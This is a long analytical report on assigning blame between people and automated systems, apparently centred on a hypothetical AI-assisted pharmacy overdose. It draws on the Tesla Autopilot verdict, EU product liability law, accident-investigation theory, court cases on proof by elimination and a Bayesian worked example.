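Tesla's cars routinely mark the local copy for deletion once the company has the data. It is less clear what happened to Tesla's own copy. Testimony from the Autopilot team indicated that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the central database, but Tesla later admitted that its servers had held the data all along. David Shoemaker, who manages the team, thought someone had probably deleted or moved the data by accident, but Law360 reports that he did not know how or why.

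The plaintiffs asked Judge Beth Bloom to decide the case in their favour, or at least to treat it as established that Autopilot was defective and unreasonably dangerous. She refused both requests in April 2025. She was not persuaded that Tesla had deliberately withheld the data or tried to destroy it, and the plaintiffs now had the data with three months left before the trial. She called Tesla's failure negligent and ordered the company to pay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering and testing the data.

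Both sides then told the jury that the data supported them. The reconstructed video showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, while planning a path straight through the parked SUV. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the car should have warned McGee that the road was ending. Tesla's lawyer said the data was "amazingly helpful" because it proved that an attentive driver would have had time to react. At 62 miles per hour, the car would have covered 170 feet in less than two seconds, though an attentive driver might have seen the end of the road much sooner.

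If the data had stayed lost and the jurors had been told to assume it was damaging, they could not have accepted Tesla's reading of it. In August 2025 the jurors put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla, so they may have accepted part of that reading. They ordered Tesla to pay $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) adds that the company had turned down a $60 million settlement.

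The jurors may also have punished Tesla for the missing data. In a motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) complained that Bloom had ruled its handling of the data irrelevant to punitive damages but still let the plaintiffs argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the alleged defects. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, told the press she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because Tesla covered up data. She was guessing, but the jurors could easily have drawn a conclusion about Tesla's motives that Bloom had found too little evidence to support.

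Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the trial evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla took the case to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In July the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a law firm and policy centre that promotes free enterprise, urged that court to cancel or reduce the punitive damages.

A different Florida judge was much harsher in another case, in which Tesla said it could not find test reports. Electrek reports that Tesla had thousands of pages of them, and that its own witness said staff could find them by clicking on hyperlinks. The judge called Tesla's claim "not credible". In October 2025 he found that Tesla had wilfully disregarded orders to produce evidence, and imposed sanctions (order quoted in CleanTechnica, 2025). So intent can be proved, but here the evidence for it came from Tesla's own witness.

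### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software, even if they were not negligent and did not mean to hide anything. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Under Article 10(1), the claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but other provisions make the defect and the link easier to prove.

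Under **Article 9**, once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the defendant must disclose the relevant evidence it has. For the patient, the order for 50 milligrams, the pharmacist's recollection and the unexplained gap might be enough. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can take steps to keep trade secrets confidential. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand. A defendant that needs evidence from the claimant can ask for it too.

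If the hospital were in an EU country and the patient sued the supplier, Article 10 would determine when the court must presume a defect or a causal link.

| Condition | What the court presumes | How it might arise in the patient's claim |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | A defect | The supplier has records of the display but does not hand them over |
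| The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect | The supplier left out a dose alarm that the law required |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use | A defect | The display was visibly adding a zero to every dose |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | A causal link | Tests show that the display sometimes adds a zero, and the patient received ten times the right dose |
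| The claimant faces excessive difficulties of proof, despite disclosure, and shows that a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both | Proof would require an explanation of how the AI model works, and other evidence makes a bad suggestion likely |

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. If the supplier produced a reliable recording of the screen showing 5, the patient could no longer rely on a presumption that the screen had shown 50.

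The first presumption is limited because Article 9 covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", which apparently excludes logs that the supplier has lost or never made. Article 9 also applies only to the defendant. If the hospital holds the logs and the patient sues only the supplier, the supplier may have nothing to disclose. The patient usually could not use the directive against the hospital, which becomes liable as a manufacturer only in special cases, such as when it substantially modifies the product.

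The second presumption partly fills this gap. According to the directive's preamble, it applies when a product lacks a means of logging that the law requires, so it covers some records that nobody made, but only if lawmakers anticipated the need for them.

The third presumption is for accidents like an exploding glass bottle, the preamble's example. American law has a similar presumption. Rabb (2026), in *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On*, reports that a Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million verdict against Ford over a modified Mustang that exploded in 2017. But a mistaken dose of 50 milligrams looks like any other dose on a screen, so this presumption may not help many people harmed by AI.

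The last may matter most for AI, because the preamble mentions claimants who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. But the directive does not define "likely". Where civil courts only require a claim to be more likely than not, showing that a defect is likely may be hardly easier than proving it. The presumption should help more in Germany, where a judge normally has to be convinced.

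Under Article 13, a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce a company's liability, although the injured person's own fault can. If the display was defective and the pharmacist carelessly missed the error, the supplier would still owe the patient full compensation. It might then recover some of the money from the pharmacist or the hospital under national law.

The directive applies to products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May from 9 December. A system the hospital installed earlier would generally stay under the 1985 directive, which had no comparable disclosure rules.

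Member states have until 9 December to write the rules into national law. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other countries had draft laws, and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. The Finnish and Swedish drafts used less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", although the directive generally forbids countries to be stricter or more lenient than it is.

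### The AI Liability Directive that the EU dropped

The Product Liability Directive offers little against a hospital that uses a sound product badly. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that someone had been at fault. It would have let courts order the providers and users of high-risk AI systems to disclose and preserve evidence. If a defendant disobeyed such an order, the court would have presumed a breach of the relevant duty of care. Under certain conditions, the court would also have presumed that a breach had caused the AI system's output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output led to the harm.

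This might have made the hospital preserve its logs, but it would probably not have helped the patient, because the proposal's preamble excluded cases in which a person considered an AI system's advice and then acted on it. The Commission reasoned that such harm could be traced to a human act, so causation was no harder to prove than usual. The pharmacist's case is a counterexample, because nobody can establish what advice the pharmacist saw, even though it is known that the pharmacist placed the order.

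In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" on it. It said it would consider making another proposal or taking a different approach. A patient who sues a hospital for using AI carelessly therefore still depends on national rules about fault and evidence.

### The makers' objections

Companies object that these rules turn them into insurers for careless users. In its motion, Tesla argued that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". McGee was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and he admitted he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. Tesla also argued that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others. If companies have to pay for the crashes those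 few drivers cause, they may stop offering the feature.

The plaintiffs had to prove a defect without a presumption, and Tesla owed only its 33 per cent share of the compensation, so the verdict is not a good example of this problem. A company can also anticipate some carelessness. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and used a camera to check that drivers were watching the road. Tesla replied that no car in 2019 had all the features they wanted and that none could have prevented the crash.

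The objection is stronger against the EU directive. McGee was a third party, so under Article 13 his share of the fault would not have reduced what Tesla owed the victims. On the jury's figures, Tesla would have owed them about $130 million in compensation instead of $43 million. The rule protects a victim if the careless user cannot pay, but it can leave a company paying for harm that was mostly somebody else's fault.

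Companies also worry about revealing trade secrets, because the patient's experts might want the system prompt, details of the training data or internal test results to investigate a bad suggestion. Reed Smith warns that disclosure could even extend to advice from in-house lawyers, because many EU countries do not protect communications with them. Courts can keep material confidential, which answers much of this concern. In many cases the claimant will not need the most sensitive material, and a record of what appeared on the screen would help the patient more than a copy of the model.

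The third objection is that presumptions reward weak claims. Inside Privacy expects the directive to increase the number of claims. A supplier without a recording of the screen may be unable to prove that the screen showed 5, just as a Horizon manager could not prove that the accounts were wrong. The right to rebut a presumption is then little use to the supplier, which might settle a claim it would have won with better records.

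Supporters can reply that an accusation alone does not trigger a presumption. The patient needs a plausible case to get disclosure, and then has to meet one of the conditions in Article 10. A supplier can also protect itself by keeping better logs, which a branch manager could not do for Horizon. But if any gap in its logs could make a company lose a lawsuit, it might store every patient's data for years, which creates privacy risks. It seems fairer to count a gap against a company only when a careful company would have kept the record, given the cost and the privacy of the people in it.

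### What a presumption leaves unexplained

Even a fair presumption does not show what caused an incident. Suppose a patient sues over an overdose and the system's supplier refuses to hand over its display records. The court presumes a defect and a causal link, the supplier cannot rebut either, and the patient wins. The refusal may be some evidence that the records are damaging, but nobody has established what was on the screen. An English criminal court trying a pharmacist over an identical overdose would start by presuming that the computer had worked, so both courts could follow their own rules correctly and reach opposite conclusions about the same kind of display.

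A presumed defect also gives engineers nothing specific to repair. The model might have suggested the wrong dose, the display might have added a zero, or the system might have fallen back on the standard adult dose because it could not retrieve the kidney results. Each would need a different fix, so a safety investigator would still have to find out what happened.

Even a verdict based on evidence can be misleading if people read the shares of fault as the probability that each party caused the harm. The jury in *Benavides* found both McGee and Tesla at fault for the crash, and assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla.

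The pharmacist's regulator would need similar care with the patient's successful claim. If the regulator treated the presumed defect as proof that the screen had shown 50, it might clear a pharmacist who had misread a 5 as 50. If the supplier had rebutted the presumption by showing that its software was generally sound, that would not prove that the pharmacist had misread the screen either.

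## The view that human error should not end an investigation

Suppose investigators recover the missing 90 seconds of the pharmacist's log and find that the screen showed 5, which the pharmacist misread as 50. Many people would close the case, because the investigators have found a human error and ruled out a wrong display. Researchers in system safety, who study how accidents arise in organisations and complex technology, would keep investigating to learn why a trained pharmacist misread the number and why nothing else in the hospital caught the mistake.

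### Why a mistake needs its own explanation

The psychologist James Reason distinguished slips made just before an accident from older weaknesses in the organisation, which he called latent conditions. A confusing screen or a missing alarm may do no harm for years, until somebody's slip combines with it. In a passage that the ATSB quotes, Reason and his co-authors accept that an operator's slip sometimes fully accounts for how an accident unfolded, but deny that "fixing" the operator is therefore the right way to prevent the next one.

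Sidney Dekker, another safety researcher, treats human error as a symptom of trouble elsewhere. He wants investigators to work out why an action made sense to the person at the time. Someone who already knows that the patient received ten times the right dose will think the misreading was obvious, but the pharmacist was reading one of hundreds of figures that day.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, also studies accidents in which no component failed. She treats safety as a problem of control, in which designers, managers and regulators all set limits on what can happen, and an accident means that those limits were inadequate. The case of the missing kidney results would fit, because the software would have worked as designed and a pharmacist who approved an ordinary-looking dose would have done what the hospital expected.

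These writers use "system" more broadly than this report does in "system fault". Their system includes the rota, the training and the managers, so proof that a bad rota led to the misreading would not establish a fault in the software. But their approach still affects when investigators can rule out a software fault. If a faint decimal point caused the misreading, investigators who stopped at "the pharmacist misread the screen" would have cleared the software without examining the part that failed.

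### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. Blaming the nearest operator protects the technology's reputation, whether or not anyone intends that.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. The nose was so high that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped announcing the stall. The pilots needed to lower the nose to recover, but whenever one of them did, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. French investigators described a combination of causes that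 included training and the feedback the pilots received, while American headlines concentrated on the pilots.

Elish also explains how certification can leave the pilot as the only possible culprit. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, even if the pilot then cannot cope. The supplier of the hospital's system could get the same protection by stating in the manual that a pharmacist must verify every dose. Any wrong suggestion that reached a patient would then count as the pharmacist's failure to verify it.

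The operators in these cases often did make mistakes. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, control room staff shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. They had no direct gauge of the water level, and the tank they used as a guide stayed full. Elish objects that press coverage made their action the main story and discussed the design of the control room only at the end.

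People do not always blame the operator. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Because of a software error, the machine indicated to the technician that it had not delivered a dose when it had, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. She expects moral crumple zones to form mainly in the first days after a well-publicised accident, especially if the machine did what its makers designed it to do. That is plausible, but she chose a few famous cases to illustrate the idea, so they cannot show how common moral crumple zones are.

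### The Erebus crash

On 28 November 1979, an Air New Zealand DC-10 on a sightseeing flight over Antarctica flew into Mount Erebus, killing all 257 people on board. The aircraft was in good order and, unlike Chinook ZD576, carried flight recorders. In the first official report, Ron Chippindale, the chief inspector of air accidents, gave the probable cause as the captain's decision to continue at low level, as Bloxham recounts in *Air N.Z.’s attack may fall on report’s reasoning*. A royal commission under Peter Mahon, a High Court judge, then cleared the crew completely.

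The New Zealand Royal Commission's *Report of the Royal Commission to Inquire into the Crash* (1981) reconstructs what the crew knew. The airline had briefed Captain Jim Collins on a route down McMurdo Sound, well to the west of Mount Erebus, and he plotted it on a map the night before the flight. About six hours before departure, airline staff changed the last leg in the computer flight plan, but nobody told the crew. The change moved the final waypoint about 27 miles east, according to LawLink (2020), and put the mountain on the route.

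On the way south, the crew checked the navigation system and found it as accurate as ever. It was following its track precisely, but the crew did not know they were on that track. Air traffic controllers also thought the aircraft would come down the Sound. They invited Collins to descend to 1,500 feet, where visibility was at least 40 miles, and he accepted. Under an unbroken layer of cloud, the crew could not see that the white ground ahead sloped upwards.

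Chippindale knew about the changed route. The *Chippindale Report* page on erebus.co.nz, a website sympathetic to the crew, quotes him as finding no evidence that the change had misled them. He and Mahon therefore agreed on the most important fact about the airline but disagreed about what the pilots had been thinking. Chippindale deduced that Collins was uncertain of his position. Mahon replied that after circling to lose height, Collins had set the aircraft to return to its programmed track, which an experienced captain would hardly do without believing he knew where it led. That action is good evidence of what Collins believed. Whether due care required him to check that belief by other means is a separate question.

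Mahon listed ten contributing factors and thought that removing any one would have prevented the disaster. The list included Collins's trust in the navigation system and his decision to descend. Mahon considered only two factors blameworthy: the airline had given the crew no map showing the computer's track, and nobody had told them about the change. So in his view a pilot's decision could contribute to the crash without being an error. He called the unannounced change the dominant cause, and attributed it less to the staff who made it than to "incompetent administrative airline procedures".

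Mahon also gave little weight to the argument that Collins had broken the altitude rules. The official minimum was 16,000 feet over the mountain and 6,000 feet in a defined area beyond it, but earlier flights had gone much lower, and he found that this was common knowledge. Similarly, if every pharmacist in a hospital skips the compulsory second check and the managers know it, one pharmacist's failure to do it is weak evidence of unusual carelessness and better evidence of poor management.

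### What the Privy Council left alone

Mahon accused airline witnesses of "an orchestrated litany of lies" and ordered the airline to pay $150,000 towards the inquiry. New Zealand's Court of Appeal set the order aside in 1981. Mahon appealed to the Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's highest court, and lost in October 1983.

NZPA's *Privy Council dismisses Mahon appeal*, a news agency report, quotes much of the judgment. The judges accepted that several executive pilots had given false evidence about low flying. But they found no evidence of any value that there was a plan to destroy incriminating documents, and concluded that Mahon had breached the rules of natural justice when he found that there had been an organised deception.

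erebus.co.nz's *Privy Council Judgement* shows that the causes of the crash were outside the scope of the Privy Council case. The airline did not dispute its blunders there, and the judges wrote that these had caused the loss of 257 lives. That supports Mahon's criticism of the airline, but it does not independently confirm his view that the pilots made no contributing error, because the judges did not rehear that question. The conflict between the two reports lasted for years, and Scoop notes that Chippindale's was the sole official account until a minister tabled Mahon's in Parliament in 1999.

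Mahon warned against being quick to infer pilot error when the evidence is ambiguous and the crew cannot testify. He then inferred a conspiracy among managers from evidence that the Privy Council found inadequate. Investigators who look beyond the operator also need good evidence before they blame other people.

### How the public divides blame

Elish's cases suggest that people blame the human too readily, and experiments partly support this. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and Levine (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a main driver and a backup who could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated each driver's blame from 0 to 100. In the first three studies they also rated how much each driver had caused the death, and the analysis combined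 the two ratings.

When only one driver made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that driver. In the first study, a mistake added about 64 points of blame, with no reliable difference between human and machine drivers. A machine that wrongly overrode a careful human therefore received more blame than the human. The results changed when the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the backup failed to intervene.

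| Study | Participants analysed | What they read | Extra blame for the human when both erred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786, recruited online | Short descriptions of a crash | 16.9 points |
| 2 | 382, recruited online | Similar descriptions | 17.5 points |
| 3 | 389, recruited online | A car that hit five people when it could have hit one | 3.6 points |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper articles | 10.7 points |
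| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US population | Realistic newspaper articles | 2.6 points |

The human received more blame in all five studies, but the size of the effect varied a lot. The smallest effect, 2.6 points out of 100, was in the nationally representative sample. Chance is an unlikely explanation for it, but a difference that small would rarely change a verdict. The human received more blame in 33 of the 40 demographic groups in that study.

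In the second study, participants blamed the machine much less when it shared the driving with a human. They gave a fully automated car 75.6 points of blame for failing to avoid the pedestrian, compared with 59.5 for a machine that was the main driver with a human backup and 48.5 for a machine that was the backup. This need not be a bias, since a driver who makes the only mistake arguably deserves more blame than one whose co-driver also made a mistake. But it gives a supplier a reason to want a pharmacist's approval on every order.

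The participants were members of the public reading about invented crashes. Awad and Levine did not test professional investigators, who have more evidence and are trained to consider other explanations. The study's results are more relevant to juries and to the public pressure on investigators.

### What to expect of someone who approves AI outputs

Legislators often rely on a person to catch an AI system's mistakes. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the lawyer Nanda Min Htin argues that such laws put a person in place without ensuring that the person can do the job. Before investigators blame the pharmacist for approving a wrong dose, they should therefore establish what a competent pharmacist could have done at the same screen.

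That depends first on what the pharmacist could see. The maximum dose on the patient's chart would have let the pharmacist catch a wrong 50 without knowing anything about the AI model. If kidney results were missing and the screen did not mention this, the pharmacist had much less information for checking the dose. Htin gives a harder example, a tool that detects tumours from patterns no doctor can see, so the doctor who approves its findings cannot check them by looking at the same image. Htin wants such tools to display their uncertainty and highlight the data behind a result, which would help if those displays were reliable.

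The pharmacist may also lack the time to check every order. Suppose they handle 320 orders in an eight-hour shift, which leaves 90 seconds for each, with no breaks. If a proper check against the chart takes four minutes, checking every order would take more than 21 hours. The pharmacist has to choose which orders to check, and will probably choose the ones that look odd.

Attention also fades when a system is usually right. If the hospital's system makes one dangerous suggestion in 5,000, this pharmacist will see one about every 16 shifts. Htin cites a 2016 experiment in which people in a simulated fire followed a robot away from a clearly marked exit, even though the robot had malfunctioned earlier. He also cites the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, whose pilots failed to monitor their engine instruments for several minutes after the automatic throttle malfunctioned.

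Finally, the pharmacist must have been free to disagree. Rejecting a suggestion might take one click, or a phone call to a busy doctor and a written explanation to a manager who counts rejections. Htin describes social workers who use predictive software in child welfare cases. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a child comes to harm, and for discrimination if they follow it and it discriminates.

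Investigators can test some of this by giving other pharmacists the same screen and workload, with a few dangerous doses among the orders. If most of them approve the 50 milligrams, it is hard to treat the approval as one person's failing. If nearly all reject it within seconds, the case against this pharmacist gets stronger, though the double shift might still explain the lapse. Pharmacists who know they are being tested will probably be more alert than usual, which would make the approval process look more reliable than it is. The test also could not show whether the screen in the incident displayed 5 or 50.

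The legal standard of care could take account of these limits. Htin uses a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, under which a party is negligent if it omits a precaution and

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a dose alarm would cost the hospital £20,000 a year, and would remove a 1-in-50 yearly chance of harm worth £2 million. The expected loss is £40,000, so the hospital was careless not to install it. For the pharmacist, the precaution is a full check of every order, which would need 21 hours in an eight-hour shift. The formula could therefore find the hospital negligent over an overdose and clear the person who approved it.

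Htin would require organisations that use AI to design the overseer's job around what people can do, and to train overseers in how the system fails. Organisations might also deliberately slow approval down, for example by having the pharmacist enter a dose before seeing the system's suggestion. This would give investigators a record of the pharmacist's own judgement, which they currently lack. But it would take time, and pharmacists would probably enter hasty guesses if a hospital kept the workload at 320 orders.

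Htin also wants courts to presume that a developer was negligent after an unexplained harm, unless the developer can show that it followed a recognised risk standard. This rule would encourage better engineering, but a developer could follow every step of the standard and still supply a screen that pharmacists misread.

### Reckless operators

Some operators do behave badly. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been streaming a television programme. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, while Uber settled with the victim's family.

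Htin sees the distraction as a predictable result of asking someone to watch a machine that rarely needs help. That is a good explanation of why someone's mind would wander, but a weaker one of why they would put on a programme. According to the ATSB, Reason accepted that a small proportion of actions deserve punishment, depending on the person's intentions and circumstances.

Even when someone has acted recklessly, the ATSB sees no reason to stop investigating, because something else might have prevented the act or limited the damage. The coroner in the Lockhart River case held the captain primarily responsible but still thought it necessary to examine what had influenced him. Uber could likewise have kept the automatic braking on, regardless of how its driver behaved.

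### Whether the pendulum has swung too far

A more serious worry is that investigators can find organisational causes in any accident, because every organisation has weaknesses. CASA, the Australian aviation regulator, told the Lockhart River inquest that the ATSB's accident model had this bias. CASA said the model assumed that some organisational influence could always have prevented the problems lower down.

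Reason had a similar concern in 1997, when he suspected that the pendulum "may have swung too far" towards causes remote from the accident. Young and colleagues agreed in 2005, and criticised the ATSB's report on the Boeing 747 that overran a runway at Bangkok. They thought the report had not sufficiently examined what they saw as the most critical event, the captain's decision to cancel a go-around (climbing away to attempt the landing again).

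The ATSB answered that investigators use its model only to come up with questions, and must test each possible factor against the evidence. Most of its investigations found no problem at the higher levels of an organisation. Under its stop rule, investigators should generally not report a safety issue that the organisation could not practicably fix. The ATSB thought many investigations deserved more criticism for not looking hard enough than for inventing problems.

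It replied that the cancelled go-around at Bangkok was one of five crew actions that had contributed to the accident. The investigators had looked for reasons for the cancellation and found none that the evidence supported. They could trace the other four actions to wider problems that might cause future accidents, so they spent much of the report on those problems.

This is a reasonable defence against the charge of bias, though the low number of organisational findings is weaker evidence than it looks. The ATSB admits that its budget often prevented it from examining wider problems in detail. The stop rule also selects for causes that an organisation can fix, so a hospital reading an investigator's list of causes should not assume that the longest entry did the most harm.

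### Whether anyone remains accountable

If every mistake has a cause, the pharmacist can blame the rota, the manager who wrote it can blame the budget, and nobody is responsible. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whom Elish cites, calls a version of this the problem of many hands. She used the Therac-25 as an example. So many programmers and executives had a part in the machine that it was hard to hold any of them to account.

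Mahon's report suggests that this is avoidable. He found ten contributing factors and still identified the two blameworthy ones and the organisations at fault. Explaining an act does not excuse it, and a disciplinary panel can judge the pharmacist's conduct once investigators have established what the job was like.

The explanation has to be specific, though. The ATSB quotes Dekker's warning that "socio-political and organizational pressures" can determine which causes people select. A hospital that investigates itself may prefer to blame the pharmacist, but it may be just as willing to accept a vague finding about "systemic issues". Investigators can make a vague finding harder to accept by reporting who set the workload at 320 orders, what that person knew about missed errors, and who had the authority to change the workload.

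## Can human error be inferred when no system fault is found?

Suppose investigators never recover the missing 90 seconds of the pharmacist's log, but they test the hospital's system for a month and find no fault. The only explanations anyone has suggested are that the system displayed the wrong information or that the pharmacist misread the screen. Inferring that the pharmacist misread it would be proof by elimination, which is sound only if the list of explanations is complete and the tests were good enough to find a fault if there was one.

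### The Popi M

The best-known English case on proof by elimination concerns the *Popi M*, a cargo ship that sank in calm seas off Algeria in August 1978. The crew heard a loud noise, and water poured into the engine room through a hole about two metres high. The owners were insured against "perils of the sea", so they had to show that one had sunk the ship. Their best explanation was a collision with a submarine. The insurers blamed wear and tear, since the ship dated from 1952 and its plating had thinned.

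The trial judge, Mr Justice Bingham, had seven reasons for thinking the submarine explanation extremely improbable. But he had also rejected the insurers' account of how the worn plating gave way. The only alternative left was some kind of wear that nobody could describe, and he chose the submarine explanation instead.

In *Rhesa Shipping Company S.A. v Edmunds (Popi M)* (1985), the House of Lords reversed the decision. Lord Brandon compared Bingham's reasoning to Sherlock Holmes's rule that whatever remains after eliminating the impossible must be true, however improbable. He gave three reasons why judges should not apply that rule. First, a judge doesn't have to choose an explanation, and can find that the party with the burden of proof has failed to prove its case. Second, the rule works only if all the relevant facts are known, and the *Popi M* lay too deep for a diver to examine the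 hole. Third, it is contrary to common sense for a judge to find that an event was extremely improbable and also more likely than not to have happened.

The last reason needs care because an unlikely event probably had an unlikely cause. Ships rarely sink in calm seas, so any explanation of the sinking would have seemed improbable the day before. The same is true of the overdose, because pharmacists rarely misread a dose by a factor of ten and screens rarely add a zero. Lord Brandon's point holds if the submarine explanation was still extremely improbable given that the ship had sunk, which seems to be how he understood Bingham's findings.

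### The cigarette and the cable

English courts still allow elimination when the remaining explanation is plausible in itself. In *Datec Electronic Holdings Ltd and Another v United Parcels Service Ltd*, the Court of Appeal accepted that an employee had probably stolen a missing package, partly because theft was far from extremely improbable. Elimination can also clear a person. Mondaq's *Ide v ATB Sales Ltd* describes a mountain biker who was found with a broken handlebar after a fall. Either the handlebar was defective and broke first, or he lost control and it broke when he landed. In *Ide v ATB Sales Ltd and Another*, the appeal judges upheld the trial judge's decision in favour of the rider. They thought it was usually safe to accept one of two theories after rejecting the other, if neither was improbable to begin with.

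*Nulty & Ors v Milton Keynes Borough Council* (2013) concerned whether a careless worker or an electrical fault had caused a fire at a recycling centre in April 2005. Michael Nulty, an electrical engineer, had been working there alone for much of the afternoon. He denied smoking inside the building, and he died before the trial. A cable from a machine that a previous operator had removed in 1996 lay near where the fire started. Nobody had realised that the cable was still live, and after the fire it had damage from arcing, in which current jumps across a gap. The council claimed that Nulty had started the fire by dropping a cigarette end, and his insurer blamed the cable.

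The trial judge ruled out an intruder and looked closely at the cable. An expert persuaded him that the fire could have caused all the arcing damage. For the cable to have started the fire, the most plausible remaining sequence was this:

1. A rat gnawed through a layer of unusually hard plastic insulation.
2. Someone moved the bare section against metal during a power cut.
3. The cable arced when the power returned, and started a smouldering fire.
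4. The cable then stayed live for more than half an hour, long enough for the flames to cause the other damage.

The judge considered this a remote possibility. He didn't think the cigarette was inherently likely either, because Nulty was a careful engineer and a former part-time fireman. But he reasoned that if the other causes were very much less likely, the cigarette became the probable cause in law. He relied on *Kiani v Land Rover Ltd & Others*, in which the court had to decide whether a worker found dead in a tank had fallen in or killed himself.

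The Court of Appeal agreed that Nulty had caused the fire but rejected the supposed rule of law. Lord Justice Toulson explained that after eliminating the alternatives, a judge must still ask whether the case for believing the remaining explanation is stronger than the case for not believing it. When there are gaps in the evidence, it can be better to remain undecided.

Some of the evidence against Nulty did not depend on ruling out other causes. He had the opportunity, and investigators had found a cigarette end near where he was working. When the police asked him for a DNA sample, he said he might have touched a cigarette end while clearing rubbish, a reply the judges found curious. The case for ruling out the cable was less complete than it looked, because the rat theory emerged only during the trial and nobody had tested whether rats would chew that plastic. Even so, a rat alone could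 not have started the fire. The finding seems reasonable, but it would have been much weaker without the cigarette end.

Toulson also argued that nobody can properly say there is a 25 per cent chance that something has happened, because it either has or it hasn't. That is true of the fire, but people can still be more or less sure about it. His warning about "pseudo-mathematics" is fair, because invented figures can easily look like measurements. But they are still useful for checking how much a conclusion depends on each assumption, and the pharmacist's figures should be read that way.

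### Calculating the odds

Suppose that either a screen fault or human error caused the overdose, but not both. Suppose also that screen faults cause 20 per cent of overdoses like this one. This is the prior, the probability of a screen fault before anyone searches the system. Finally, suppose that a search finds a real fault 60 per cent of the time and never reports a fault that isn't there.

Imagine 100 such overdoses. Screen faults caused 20 of them, and the search finds 12 of those faults and misses 8. Human error caused the other 80, and the search finds nothing in any of them. So there are 88 cases in which the search finds nothing, and human error caused 80 of them, or 91 per cent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

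(0.8 × 1) ÷ (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.8 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 0.91.

By the American research that put the criminal standard at 90 per cent or more, a 91 per cent probability of human error would be enough for a conviction. But the probability was already 80 per cent before the search, so the search added only 11 points. Like the ATSB's engine statistic, the 91 per cent describes cases in general, so it would be the same whether the pharmacist was careful or careless.

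Now suppose the logs are lost, and without them a search finds only 2 of the 20 real faults, or 10 per cent, and misses 18. Human error then accounts for 80 of the 98 cases in which the search finds nothing, or 82 per cent. A month of testing has raised the figure by only two points, from 80 per cent.

If screen faults cause half of such overdoses, the same poor search misses 45 of the 50 faults in every 100 cases. It finds no fault in 95 cases, and human error caused 50 of those, or 53 per cent. The table shows how this percentage depends on the search and the prior.

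| Chance that the search finds a real fault | Human error, if faults cause 20% of overdoses | Human error, if faults cause 50% |
|---|---|---|
| No search at all | 80% | 50% |
| 10% | 82% | 53% |
| 60% | 91% | 71% |
| 90% | 98% | 91% |

The missing 90 seconds may also be evidence of a fault, because a display crash could explain both the gap and a wrong figure. Suppose such a gap occurs in 50 per cent of screen faults and only 10 per cent of human errors. With the original 20 per cent prior, 100 incidents would include 20 faults, 10 of them with a gap, and 80 human errors, 8 of them with a gap. The poor search would find one of those 10 faults, leaving 9 faults and 8 human errors. A fault is then the more likely cause, at 53 per cent.

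Investigators who treated the gap in the log only as an obstacle would put the probability of human error at 82 per cent, while those who also counted it as evidence would put it at 47 per cent. The difference depends entirely on how often the log has gaps when the screen is wrong compared with when it is right. If a busy server drops entries equally often in both cases, the figure returns to 82 per cent. Finding out why the log has a gap may therefore be more useful than another month of testing.

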